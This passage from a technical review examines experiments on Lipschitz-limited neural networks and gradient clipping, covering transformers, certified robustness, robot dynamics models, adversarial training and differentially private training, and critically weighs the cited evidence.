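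The two networks differed in their behaviour as well as their Lipschitz bounds. But they also used different optimizers, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the soft cap. The 500-fold gap is between upper bounds, and the true sensitivities may be much closer together. Convolutional networks classify CIFAR-10 far more accurately than 45%, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much accuracy a strong classifier would lose under a limit.

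### Transformers with a limit on every layer

On Shakespeare's text, a transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29 and an accuracy of 60%. A public baseline had reached a loss of 1.47 with a larger network and 5,000 training steps instead of 2,000. The results aren't directly comparable, because the baseline also used AdamW and, according to Newhouse and colleagues, may not have been carefully tuned. Their result depended on making earlier layers learn more slowly than later ones, a trick they can't explain. Their lowest loss, 1.20, came from a network with a bound of about 6.

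The harder test was a transformer with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text. A strong baseline came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. The baseline predicted 39.4% of tokens correctly after training on 0.7 billion tokens, which takes about three minutes on eight processors.

Newhouse's team then removed layer normalisation and two other techniques that keep a transformer's activations (its internal values) within a safe range. They changed the residual connections and attention to give the network a finite Lipschitz bound, and limited every weight matrix after each training step. For comparison, they trained LipsFormer, an earlier transformer design that also has a finite bound but whose weights are not limited during training.

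| Network | Limit per layer | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | None | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
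| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

A bound of 10 nearly halved the accuracy and gave a loss of 5.05, compared with 3.28 for the baseline. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain. It was about 156 with the bound and 27 for the baseline. Rescaling the finished network's scores would not close the accuracy gap, because it does not change which token scores highest. Only the limit of 16 matched the baseline, and that run used four times as many tokens.

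The clearest benefit was stability. With the same architectural changes but no limits on the weights, training diverged, whereas with limits it was stable even at 16 per layer. Newhouse's team suggest that limits could also prevent loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss) in much larger models, but they leave this open because their runs lasted only minutes.

### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ can tell us

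The number is as large as 10²⁶⁴ because the calculation multiplies the worst cases of all the layers. The transformer has 24 residual connections, 12 around attention blocks and 12 around feed-forward blocks. Each feed-forward block contains two weight matrices, and if both have a norm of 16, the block can amplify a change 256-fold. The residual connection adds 1/24 of the block's output to 23/24 of its input, which lowers the factor to about 11.6. Together, the 12 feed-forward blocks contribute a factor of about 6 × 10¹², a tiny part of the total.

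Attention accounts for almost all the rest. Newhouse and colleagues prove that an attention layer's constant is at most the size of its values times the larger of the sizes of its queries and keys, or 1 if that product is below 1. Without layer normalisation, the calculation never resets these sizes between layers. If every matrix is at its limit, activations could grow 11.6-fold at each connection, to a typical size of about 10²⁵ by the end. The bound on a late attention layer therefore has dozens of digits, and the calculation multiplies the bounds of all twelve attention layers.

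The trained network's largest activation over a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, far below this worst case. This strongly suggests that the bound is loose, but it does not measure sensitivity, because a network with small activations can still react strongly to a small change. Small activations are also possible without the limits, since LipsFormer's largest was 61 with no limit on its weights.

The bound shows that the network has a finite Lipschitz constant, which an ordinary transformer lacks, but it is too large to give a useful certificate. With a margin of 10, the certified radius would be about 7 × 10⁻²⁶⁴, while standard 32-bit numbers can't represent positive values smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵. The bound also can't be used to rank networks by sensitivity, so the hard cap's bound of 10¹⁰⁵ is no evidence that its network is less sensitive than the one with a bound of 10¹³⁴.

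Even the bound of 10 guarantees little about text. The input token vectors have size at most 1, so replacing one word with another can move a vector by up to 2. The scores may then move by up to 20, which is more than enough to change the predicted word.

### Training against the product bound itself

Kuang and colleagues tested whether the product bound works as a training target even though it is loose. They add μ times the bound to the loss and, from time to time, multiply μ by the current bound divided by the target. With a target of 10, a bound of 20 doubles μ and a bound of 5 halves it.

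They combined this penalty with an activation that removes some causes of looseness in the product bound. It replaces each hidden number x with the pair cos x and sin x, a point on a circle of radius 1. If x changes slightly, the point moves the same distance along the circle, so the activation never shrinks a small change as ReLU can. A weighted sum of cos x and sin x can also produce a sine wave with any shift, so the hidden layers need no biases. Each unit also has a learned scale λ, which changes the circle's radius without changing the bound.

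The classification test used MNIST's handwritten digits and ten limits on the whole network's Lipschitz constant, from 10 to 100. Kuang's team compared their method with four designs that satisfy the limit by construction. One uses almost-orthogonal layers, and two use residual layers of the kind that represents |x| with a constant of 1. The fourth, called Sandwich, builds the activation into a layer whose matrices together satisfy the limit. The team also trained a ReLU network with the same penalty to separate the penalty's effect from the activation's.

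| Limit | Lowest training loss among the four designs | Penalty with ReLU | Penalty with cosine and sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.30 × 10⁻³ | 5.48 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 27.8 | 4.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.04 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.70 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 2.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

Among the four designs, the cosine and sine network had the lowest training loss at seven of the ten limits, and one of the residual designs had the lowest at the three tightest. At the three loosest limits, the ReLU network with the penalty beat all four designs, so the penalty alone was enough there. At a limit of 10, the ReLU network's loss was about eleven times that of the best design.

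These differences in loss have little effect on the certified radius. With two labels, a small cross-entropy loss is roughly e^(−margin), so losses of 8.40 × 10⁻⁹ and 2.09 × 10⁻⁸ correspond to margins of about 18.6 and 17.7. A loss 2.5 times lower therefore widens the margin, and with it the certified radius, by only about 5%. Changing the Lipschitz limit has a much larger effect. By the same approximation, the typical certified radius of the cosine and sine network is about 0.13 at a limit of 100 and 0.53 at a limit of 10. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit, so the task is too easy to show which method classifies better.

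The gains were larger for autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder that reconstructs its data perfectly preserves every difference between images, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 1. Kuang and colleagues limited the constant to 1, measured using a distance that the network learns during training.

The baseline was principal component analysis, which has the lowest reconstruction error of any linear method. With 32 numbers per image, its error was 0.01724, compared with 0.01328 for the cosine and sine network. Across five sizes, from 8 to 128 numbers, the network's error was 12% to 24% lower than the baseline's. The other Lipschitz-limited networks, including the ReLU network with the penalty, did about as well as the linear method or worse, so the gain in this experiment needed both the new activation and the penalty.

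Together, the results on the two tasks show that a loose bound can be a good training target, though Kuang's team tested this only on small images of digits.

### Certified accuracy and how training raises it

Image classifiers are usually judged by their certified accuracy at a chosen radius, which is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. At a radius of 0, this equals ordinary accuracy, known as clean accuracy, and it never rises as the radius grows. Evaluating a Lipschitz-limited classifier therefore involves both the clean accuracy it loses compared with an ordinary network and the further accuracy it loses at each radius.

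Brau and colleagues chose not to rank the known layer designs by certified accuracy. They argue that the best design depends on the available memory and compute, the architecture and the target radius. Instead, they compare how much different changes to training contribute.

One change is to use a hinge loss, which is zero once an example's margin exceeds √2 × K × r and otherwise equals the shortfall. Here K is the network's Lipschitz constant and r is the target radius. With K = 1 and r = 0.5, the target margin is 0.71, so a margin of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.21 and a margin of 1.4 gives a loss of zero. Training with cross-entropy would keep increasing the second example's margin.

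Another method, GloRo, adds an extra label to the classifier, with a score equal to the second-highest score plus √2 × K × r. If the top two scores are 2.1 and 0.7 and K = 1, the extra score is 1.41 at a radius of 0.5, so the original label still has the highest score and the answer is certified. At a radius of 1, the extra label has the highest score, 2.11, so the network can't certify its answer. Training with ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of labels rewards certified answers. A later method pushes less hard to widen margins that are already comfortable, which leaves more of the network's capacity for other examples.

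More training data also raises certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues report gains of up to 8% from adding artificially generated images. They cite Prach and Lampert, who found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5%. At that rate, a 20% gain would take 16 times as much data, so large gains would be hard to get from more data alone.

Networks without certificates suggest how far this could go. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier that Brau's team cite trained on 300 million generated images, alongside deliberately altered ones, and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It classified 74% of images correctly under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained it, fitted a curve to their results and predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their classifier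 used.

### Is the accuracy loss inherent?

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the radius is large enough. Suppose two images with different correct labels are a distance d apart. No classifier can label both correctly and certify both at a radius above d/2, because the point halfway between them would need both labels. Below that radius, this argument doesn't imply any loss.

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the drop in classification accuracy to the training objective, because limiting the Lipschitz constant does not rule out any pattern of answers. Accuracy depends on how the loss function balances wide margins on some images against correct answers on others. The trade-off that temperature controls fits this view.

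Others point to the weaknesses of particular layers. Moore and colleagues say that forcing every layer to be orthogonal can leave a network with too little expressive power and make training unstable. Anil and colleagues proved that ReLU networks with Lipschitz-limited layers can't represent |x| without weakening the gradient. Brau and colleagues cite experiments in which residual layers improved performance, and Kuang and colleagues found a large difference between activation functions when the Lipschitz limit was tight. The approximation results for single-output residual networks suggest that a better architecture can recover much of the lost expressive power.

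The data explanation has the most direct measurements, because certified accuracy rises with more training images even when the layer design stays the same. The three explanations can all be true. In image classification, the evidence mostly suggests that better training can reduce the loss of accuracy, but the 90% plateau suggests that some loss would remain.

Regression is different because the target outputs are fixed and a network can't rescale them. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 can't learn the rule y = 100x, however long it trains. At best, it fits a line with a tenth of the correct slope. If the true function is steeper than the limit allows, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

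### Learned limits in robot control

Moore and colleagues deliberately accepted that loss in their models of a four-legged robot, which use learned limits. When a foot hits the ground, the robot's velocity changes almost instantly, so an accurate model has very steep slopes at that point.

A controller plans by using the model to simulate a sequence of movements, computing a cost such as the deviation from the desired speed, and adjusting the movements to lower that cost. One of the two planners in the study makes these adjustments by following the model's derivatives, which are part of the network's input Jacobian. A model that is too sensitive therefore gives this planner erratic directions.

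The network with learned limits had a total budget of 10,000. Its average one-step prediction error was 0.571, 20% higher than a standard network's 0.476, but it did better in simulated control. The table gives the average cost over five 11-second trials with the derivative-based planner, and the number of trials in which neither the robot's body nor its hips touched the ground.

| Task | Standard network | Standard network, training stopped early | Learned limits |
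|---|---|---|---|
| Trotting in place | 2.5 (5 of 5) | 2.2 (5 of 5) | 1.9 (5 of 5) |
| Trotting forward | 3.9 (5 of 5) | 4.4 (5 of 5) | 3.5 (5 of 5) |
| Trotting left | 256 (0 of 5) | 4.3 (5 of 5) | 4.0 (5 of 5) |
| Galloping | 53 (0 of 5) | 23 (0 of 5) | 15 (5 of 5) |

Sensitivity grows as training continues, so stopping early is a simpler alternative to limiting Lipschitz constants. Early stopping fixed the left trot, but the network failed at galloping and succeeded in only three of five trials when trotting to the right.

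Moore's team also changed the loss function to one that gives less weight to rare, very large errors, and tested that change separately. With an ordinary squared-error loss, the left trot still failed in all five trials without learned limits and succeeded in all five with them. With the second planner, which tries many random sequences and uses no derivatives, the limits raised the number of successful left trots from zero to five out of five. Five trials are few, and the cost of the failed runs varied greatly, but the limits helped with both planners and both loss functions.

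Networks with very tight budgets learned slowly, and those with loose budgets behaved like standard networks. Beyond 50,000 training steps, control kept improving only for networks with budgets of 10,000 or less. The budget is an upper bound, and the true Lipschitz constants may be far lower, so even 10,000 can be a meaningful limit.

The way a network learns its limits also matters, especially in larger networks. With about 6 million weights, the exponential version met its budget after 20,400 steps and had a control cost of 11.6, while the older softplus version took 49,600 steps and had a control cost of 14.7. With about 24 million weights, the softplus version never met its budget. For a time it had the lowest prediction error in this comparison, about 0.75, but its control cost was 89.5, against 11.8 for the exponential version. Late in training, its input layer's Lipschitz constant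 fell to about 0.01, its error rose to 1.39, and only 14% of trials succeeded.

The robot experiments are the strongest evidence that limiting a layer's Lipschitz constant can improve a complete system while making its predictions less accurate. The most accurate models gave the planner the worst derivatives, so prediction error is a poor guide to sensitivity.

### A Lipschitz-based optimizer for language models

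In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study whether language models can learn "impossible languages", artificial versions of English that break the patterns of human language, for example by reversing every sentence or shuffling its words. In part of the study, they test a training method that limits layers' Lipschitz constants, which they call the Lipschitz-Optimizer, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model already trained on ordinary text.

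Each step of the method starts with an AdamW update. It then shrinks the weights slightly and caps their singular values at a threshold. Finally, it pulls each weight matrix back towards its starting value, to within a distance that training adjusts, and caps the singular values again.

Perplexity fell by about 4% to 7% on the six altered languages tested. It went from 7.37 to 6.97 on the version with a fixed shuffling rule, and from 5.07 to 4.81 on the fully reversed version. The new method needed about 200 steps to reach the loss that standard training reached in 500.

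Jia and colleagues credit the Lipschitz constraint for the gain, but they test the method's steps only in combination. Shrinking the weights and keeping them near their starting values are both known to help when a model trains further on a small amount of data, and either could explain the gain. They don't measure the model's Lipschitz constant or its local sensitivity before and after, so the results don't show whether the method made the model less sensitive.

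They also report that the model did better on some altered languages than on natural English, but this compares altered text under the new method with natural text under standard training. For example, the fully reversed version reached 4.81 with the new method, while its natural counterpart reached 5.00 without it. A fair test would use the same method for both.

Their theoretical argument also has a gap. They apply the product bound to the whole model, wrongly assuming that residual connections can't raise it. Capping the singular values still limits how much each weight matrix can amplify a change, but it does not prove their bound for the whole model.

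## Experiments that clip gradients

Most experiments on gradient clipping measure how well training went, using the loss, the finished network's accuracy, or the size of its gradients. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, also measured accuracy under attack, which depends on how sensitive the network is. None of the results below compares a network's Lipschitz constant or input Jacobian with and without clipping, so they give only indirect evidence on whether clipping lowers sensitivity.

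### Clipping in fast adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool by training it on images that an attack has altered to raise the loss. In the ZeroGrad experiments, the attack could change each pixel by at most 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong attack, takes several small steps and recomputes the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel before each one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that moves every pixel by the same distance, up if its derivative is positive and down if it is negative. On CIFAR-10, 30 epochs of training took 124 minutes with ten-step PGD and about 23 minutes with FGSM.

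Training on the fast attack can fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Within one epoch, accuracy under a PGD attack collapses, sometimes to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM keeps rising. The network has then learned to resist only the one-step attack. Golgooni and colleagues found that the two attacks pushed 17.6% of pixels in different directions in the epoch before a collapse and 48.5% in the epoch after it, close to the 50% expected by chance.

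Golgooni's team start their explanation with pixels whose derivative is close to zero. If a pixel's derivative is 0.001, FGSM raises the pixel by 8 levels. If a small weight update changes the derivative to −0.001, FGSM lowers the pixel by 8 levels instead, so a tiny change in the network moves that pixel of the training image by 16 levels. The team argue that such jumps can cause a very large weight update when training is close to a minimum of the loss. In one run, several of the network's weight matrices changed sharply in the same epoch in which accuracy under attack collapsed. This timing doesn't prove that the update caused the collapse, and the team leave open why a large update would destroy robustness.

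If large updates are the cause, clipping the parameter gradient should help. Golgooni's team tested this on CIFAR-10 with a version of FGSM that starts from a random change to the image. They trained for 30 epochs with three random seeds at each clipping threshold, then attacked the test images with 50-step PGD.

| Clipping threshold | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Best seed under attack |
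|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 46.7% ± 0.3 | 35.1% ± 0.04 | 35.2% |
| 0.06 | 69.0% ± 0.6 | 45.5% ± 0.2 | 45.7% |
| 0.10 | 78.2% ± 2.1 | 31.1% ± 22.0 | 48.5% |

At 0.10, the mean, spread and best result are consistent with three runs that reached about 48.5%, 45% and 0%, so one run seems to have collapsed despite the clipping. At 0.02, no run collapsed, but the network learned so slowly that it misclassified more than half of the unaltered images.

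Simpler remedies did better than the compromise at the middle threshold, 0.06. FGSM with a smaller step and no clipping reached 84.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.1% under attack. This matched the robustness of clipping at 0.06, with 15 points more clean accuracy. The remedy that gives the paper its name sets the smallest 35% of the pixel derivatives to zero before the attack takes their signs. It reached 81.6% on unaltered images and 47.6% under attack, and added almost no training time. It acts on the loss's derivative with respect to the input, where the problem arises according to the explanation, while clipping only limits the weight update that follows.

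The table doesn't show whether tighter clipping itself makes a network less sensitive. At a threshold of 0.02, accuracy under attack is 75% of clean accuracy, compared with 66% at 0.06 and 61% for a network trained on ten-step PGD. But a tightly clipped network has also moved less from its starting weights, and Khromov and Singh found that sensitivity grows as training proceeds. Stopping an unclipped run early might have given the same ratio. A fair comparison would need an unclipped network with the same clean accuracy, which the experiment doesn't include. Golgooni's team describe the test as initial results for future research.

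### Networks without batch normalisation

Clipping more clearly helps keep training stable. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each hidden value using its average and spread over the current batch. This allows large step sizes but makes the output for one training image depend on the other images in its batch. Brock and colleagues removed batch normalisation from residual networks. To keep training from diverging, they used adaptive clipping, which limits the gradient for each row of weights relative to the size of those weights.

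In "High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization", the best network trained only on ImageNet labelled 86.5% of the test images correctly, a record at the time. A smaller one matched the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading network, and trained up to 8.7 times as fast. The networks also used a new architecture and a heavily tuned training recipe, so these results don't show how much the clipping contributed.

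In a narrower test, Brock and colleagues compared residual networks at different batch sizes. With adaptive clipping, networks without batch normalisation kept their accuracy at batches of up to 4,096 images. Clipping made much less difference at small batch sizes. Larger batches, trained with larger steps, also needed tighter clipping thresholds. Clipping therefore helped mainly by making large steps safe, so the result is weak evidence about the sensitivity of the finished network.

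### One threshold or many

A clipping threshold that is too low slows learning, and one that is too high lets harmful updates through. A single threshold for all layers can do both at once because gradient sizes differ between layers. In *Gradient Shaping Beyond Clipping*, You and Liu (2025) report that they differ by more than a factor of ten between layers of a transformer.

Suppose two layers usually have gradients of length 5 and 0.05, and an engineer applies a threshold of 1 to each layer separately. Clipping then shrinks the first layer's gradient at every step. The second layer's gradient can jump to 0.5, ten times its usual length, and still pass unclipped. Global clipping at 1 would shrink the second layer's gradient fivefold along with the first's, which is the spill-over effect.

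A global threshold of 1 is a common default. According to You and Liu, gradient norms after the early phase of training are typically below 1 in about 80% of steps and below 2 in about 98%. A threshold of 1 therefore clips about one step in five, and in most of those it shrinks the gradient by less than half. They see these norms as a pattern in common training setups that may not hold when the architecture, optimizer or batch size changes.

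SPAMP gives each layer a threshold that follows a moving average of its gradient norm. It also raises the size of each gradient entry to a power between 0.7 and 1, depending on how large the layer's gradient is compared with its threshold. At a power of 0.7, entries of 0.01 and 0.0001 become about 0.040 and 0.0016, so the larger is 25 times the smaller instead of 100 times. If the resulting gradient's norm still exceeds the threshold, SPAMP scales the gradient down. The power changes the gradient's direction within a layer, which ordinary clipping doesn't do.

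You and Liu measured accuracy on images and film-review sentences, and perplexity on Wikipedia text. They averaged the results for CIFAR-10, film reviews and Wikipedia text over three seeds.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 18-layer network | ImageNet, 50-layer network | Film reviews | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 85.1% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 41.2 |
| Global clipping at 1 | 88.3% | 75.3% | 88.7% | 35.5 |
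| SPAMP | 90.3% | 76.6% | 90.6% | 30.4 |

SPAMP's lead over fixed clipping shrinks when fixed clipping gets a warm-up, an initial period in which the step size rises gradually. Global clipping with a warm-up reached 89.1% on CIFAR-10 and a perplexity of 33.9. You and Liu point out that warm-up and clipping both limit the product of the step size and the gradient norm.

Several details weaken this evidence. An 18-layer residual network with a standard training recipe reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10, so all the baselines are weak, and a better-tuned one might gain less from SPAMP. In a separate test of SPAMP's components, the full method scored 91.3% on CIFAR-10, one point higher than in the main comparison. You and Liu also report products of step size and gradient norm as high as 2.78 under fixed clipping. With a threshold of 1 and the stated step size of 0.001, this product can't exceed 0.001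 after clipping, so the reported numbers must describe some other quantity.

The component test also casts doubt on the case for separate thresholds. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points when global control replaced per-layer control, and by 2.6 points when ordinary clipping replaced the power transformation. If these numbers are right, most of SPAMP's gain comes from reshaping the gradient, not from treating layers separately.

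### Clipping groups of weights in language models

Li and colleagues tested separate thresholds for different groups of weights on language models of about 7 billion parameters. Their method, AGGC, groups the weights by function, so that all the query matrices form one group and all the value matrices another. Each group has an allowed range around the moving average of its own gradient norm, and this range narrows during training. AGGC scales a group's gradient down if its norm is above the range and up if it is below, so a group's weights can keep changing after its gradient has nearly vanished.

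Their baseline was LoRA, which adapts a trained model with fewer resources by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. They compared LoRA alone, LoRA with AGGC, and full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. They then tested the models on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), two sets of programming tasks, and a conversation test scored from 1 to 10 (MT-Bench).

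| Model and test | LoRA | LoRA with AGGC | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, GSM8K | 42.9% | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 69.5% | 72.9% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-7B, GSM8K | 75.1% | 78.5% | 72.1% |
| Gemma-7B, MATH | 30.4% | 29.8% | 22.7% |
| LLaMA 2-7B, MT-Bench | 4.59 | 2.95 | 4.91 |

AGGC beat plain LoRA in 13 of 15 comparisons, and the exceptions are in the last two rows. Li's team attributes the low conversation score to a known fault in which a model fails to end its answer, rather than to weaker reasoning. But LLaMA 2 scored 4.59 with plain LoRA on the same test, so AGGC may have caused the fault.

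Li's team argue that ordinary global clipping harms stable groups, but they didn't compare their method with it, so the results can't show whether separate ranges work better or whether any form of clipping would have given the same gain. Narrowing the range over time accounts for part of the benefit. Mistral-7B scored 71.4% on GSM8K with a fixed range and 72.9% with a narrowing one.

AGGC averaged 90.1 and LoRA 88.5 on a set of language-understanding tasks, but here too their training settings differed. On paraphrase recognition, for example, AGGC scored 93.0% after 50 epochs and LoRA 90.0% after 10, so the extra training could explain the gap.

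The gains were smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for correct answers. AGGC raised the mathematics scores of three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters by 0 to 2.2 points over standard training. Memory use rose by 0.6 to 5 gigabytes. Gradient norms became much smoother in the fine-tuning runs, but AGGC smooths them by design because it rescales every gradient into a range.

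### Clipping singular values

Spectral clipping, which caps the singular values of each layer's gradient matrix, requires more computation than global, per-layer or group clipping, which all treat a gradient as a list of numbers. Finding every singular value of a large matrix at each step would be too slow, so Yukhimchuk and colleagues estimate only the ten largest and subtract whatever exceeds the threshold. If more than ten exceed it, the others remain unclipped, so this faster version doesn't strictly guarantee the limit on how much a layer's spectral norm can grow in one step.

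Yukhimchuk and colleagues compared spectral clipping with norm clipping mainly by training loss. On a small language model trained on Shakespeare's text, gradient descent with momentum reached a loss 8.2% lower with spectral clipping than with norm clipping after two hours. On GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on web text, the loss was 2.6% lower after 45 minutes. These comparisons use equal running time, so they include the time spent finding the singular values. Spectral clipping also gave a lower training loss on GPT-2 with Adam and Muon, though they truncated the axes of those graphs to highlight the differences.

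Spectral clipping also gave the best validation accuracy in an eight-epoch CIFAR-10 run, ahead of norm clipping and no clipping. A lower training loss after a fixed time shows faster optimisation, but a network that fits its data faster may also become sensitive faster.

In another test, they trained a four-layer network to multiply three numbers and added artificial noise to the gradients at a random 10% of steps. The noise had a single non-zero singular value and was occasionally enormous. Spectral clipping kept the loss low over a wider range of thresholds and step sizes than norm clipping did. A threshold set from recent singular values worked best and needed no manual tuning. However, spectral clipping does the least damage when it removes noise with one large singular value, so this test favours the method.

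Yukhimchuk's team give each layer its own threshold to avoid clipping some layers too much and others too little, but they don't measure how often either happens.

### Clipping each example

Clipping a batch's average gradient can miss an extreme gradient from a single example. Suppose a batch has 64 examples, one of which has a gradient of length 640 while the others are near zero. The average has length about 10, so clipping it at 15 does nothing, even though one example determines almost the whole step. Clipping each example's gradient at 45 before averaging reduces the outlier's contribution from about 10 to about 0.7.

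Nobile and Grohs found this pattern when they trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs. They tried several thresholds and step sizes for each method and compared the methods at their best settings.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 81.0% | 58.0% | 119 minutes |
| Clipping the batch at 15 | 81.2% | 58.8% | 122 minutes |
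| Clipping each example at 45 | 88.9% | 64.6% | 162 minutes |

Batch clipping changed only about one gradient in 750, so it behaved almost like no clipping. Clipping each example's gradient separately changed roughly 11 of the 64 gradients in a typical batch. This made training slower, but the network still reached higher accuracy in the same time. The unclipped run finished after 119 minutes with 58.9% accuracy on validation images, and by then the network trained with per-example clipping had already reached 64.4%.

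Training accuracy rose more than test accuracy, so the gap between them grew. This agrees with Pascanu and colleagues' conclusion that clipping helps the optimizer fit the data and does not restrain the model. It also gives no reason to expect a less sensitive network, since a network that fits more of its training images often has to change its outputs more sharply between them.

A constant threshold did better than the rising one that the theory requires. After 40 epochs, validation accuracy was 60.2% with a constant threshold, 59.4% with the best rising one, and 57.8% with batch clipping.

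On GPT-2, the extra computing time needed to clip each example's gradient outweighed the benefit, so Nobile and Grohs tried a faster version. Batches for large models are often split into small pieces because the whole batch doesn't fit in memory, and the standard advice is to clip once, after adding up the gradients from all the pieces. Nobile and Grohs instead clipped the gradient from each piece of 8 text sequences before adding the gradients from 64 pieces together.

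This lowered the validation loss by 0.006 to 0.009 at each of three step sizes, from 3.292 to 3.283 in the best case, and added about 1% to the training time on a single processor. Raising the step size from the lowest to the highest of the three lowered the loss by about 0.057, at least six times as much.

### Private training with and without clipping

Differentially private training normally clips each example's gradient to limit "sensitivity". In this setting, the word means the most that adding or removing one training example can change the batch's gradient, rather than how much the network's output responds to a change in its input. If clipping limits each gradient to length 1 and a batch has 100 examples, one example can change the average by at most 0.01. The algorithm adds random noise in proportion to this limit.

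The number ε measures the strength of the privacy guarantee. Adding or removing one example can change the probability of any training result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance called δ. This factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1, 22,000 when ε is 10, and 485 million when ε is 20. Béthune and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that ε should be at most 10 even for mild guarantees.

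*DP-SGD Without Clipping* replaced clipping with Lipschitz limits on the layers, which bound every example's gradient in advance. It compared the two approaches on nine tabular datasets in which the network had to detect unusual records. The score was the percent chance that the network ranks a random unusual record above a random normal one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

Clipping scored higher on six datasets, the Lipschitz network on two, and they tied on one. Most gaps were about a point or less, and the averages over all nine were 88.0 for clipping and 87.9 for the Lipschitz network. The largest gaps were on a marketing campaign dataset of 32,950 records, where clipping led by 90.0 to 82.2, and a yeast dataset of 1,187 records, where the Lipschitz network led by 75.1 to 66.8. Both methods were tuned with a broad search over training settings, and the reported guarantees don't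 account for the privacy lost in that search.

A Lipschitz network also provides certified radii, which an ordinary privately trained network can't. Béthune and colleagues measured certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several radii and loss temperatures, with ε = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Temperature | No change to the image | Radius 1/255 | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.4% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
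| 0.22 | 44.4% | 39.1% | 11.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.74 | 38.4% | 36.4% | 24.1% | 13.0% |
| 5.40 | 32.5% | 31.4% | 25.5% | 19.7% |

Raising the temperature from its lowest value to 0.22 lowers clean accuracy by only 3 points and raises certified accuracy at the smallest radius from 5.9% to 39.1%. All of these accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, even though ε = 20 is a very weak privacy guarantee. The networks used no pre-training or data augmentation, both of which usually help private training.

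The Lipschitz method also took less time and memory than three software libraries that clip each example, when Béthune and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 using networks of 130,000 to 2 million parameters. Its advantage grew with the batch size, because the projection that enforces the layer limits takes the same amount of computation for any batch. Large batches are useful in private training because each example has less influence on the average, so the algorithm can add less noise. Faster ways of clipping have narrowed the Lipschitz method's advantage. With the one Nobile and Grohs used, training took only about 1.3 times as long as with batch clipping.

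Barczewski and Ramon cap the norm of each layer's weights instead of clipping gradients. Their gradient bound depends on the current weights, not on the data. Those weights already contain the noise from earlier steps, so calculating the bound uses no extra privacy budget.

Barczewski and Ramon's method also needs a change to normalisation layers, because these can greatly amplify small differences. They divide the hidden values by the standard deviation only when it is above 1, so the layer never amplifies a change. They report that the method outperforms existing approaches on a range of popular datasets.

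Because Béthune and colleagues do not clip each example's gradient, they have a problem late in training, when the real gradients shrink but the noise, which depends on the largest possible gradient, stays the same.

To fix this, they instead clip the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output scores. This takes little computation because each example has only a few scores. A tighter bound on this gradient tightens the bound on every layer's parameter gradient, so the algorithm can add less noise.

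This kind of clipping can affect robustness directly. If a two-label classifier's Lipschitz limit and bounded inputs keep its score between −1 and 1, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score ranges in magnitude from 0.27 for a confidently correct answer to 0.73 for a confidently wrong one. Clipping at 0.2 makes the magnitude 0.2 for every example, so training pushes as hard to widen the margin of a correctly classified image as to correct a mistake. Béthune and colleagues prove that such clipping gives each step the same direction as a step on a loss that rewards only large average margins.

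Earlier experiments with that loss produced classifiers with larger certified radii but lower clean accuracy. The larger radii depend on the Lipschitz limit, because without one the network could widen its margins by scaling up its scores. To protect accuracy, Béthune and colleagues set the threshold so that it clips at most about 10% of the examples.

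## A fault-detection network that uses both controls

Altinses and Schwung (2026), in *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning*, combine layer limits and gradient clipping in one network. They want the part that detects faults to react strongly to small changes, and the part that repairs faults to hardly react at all.

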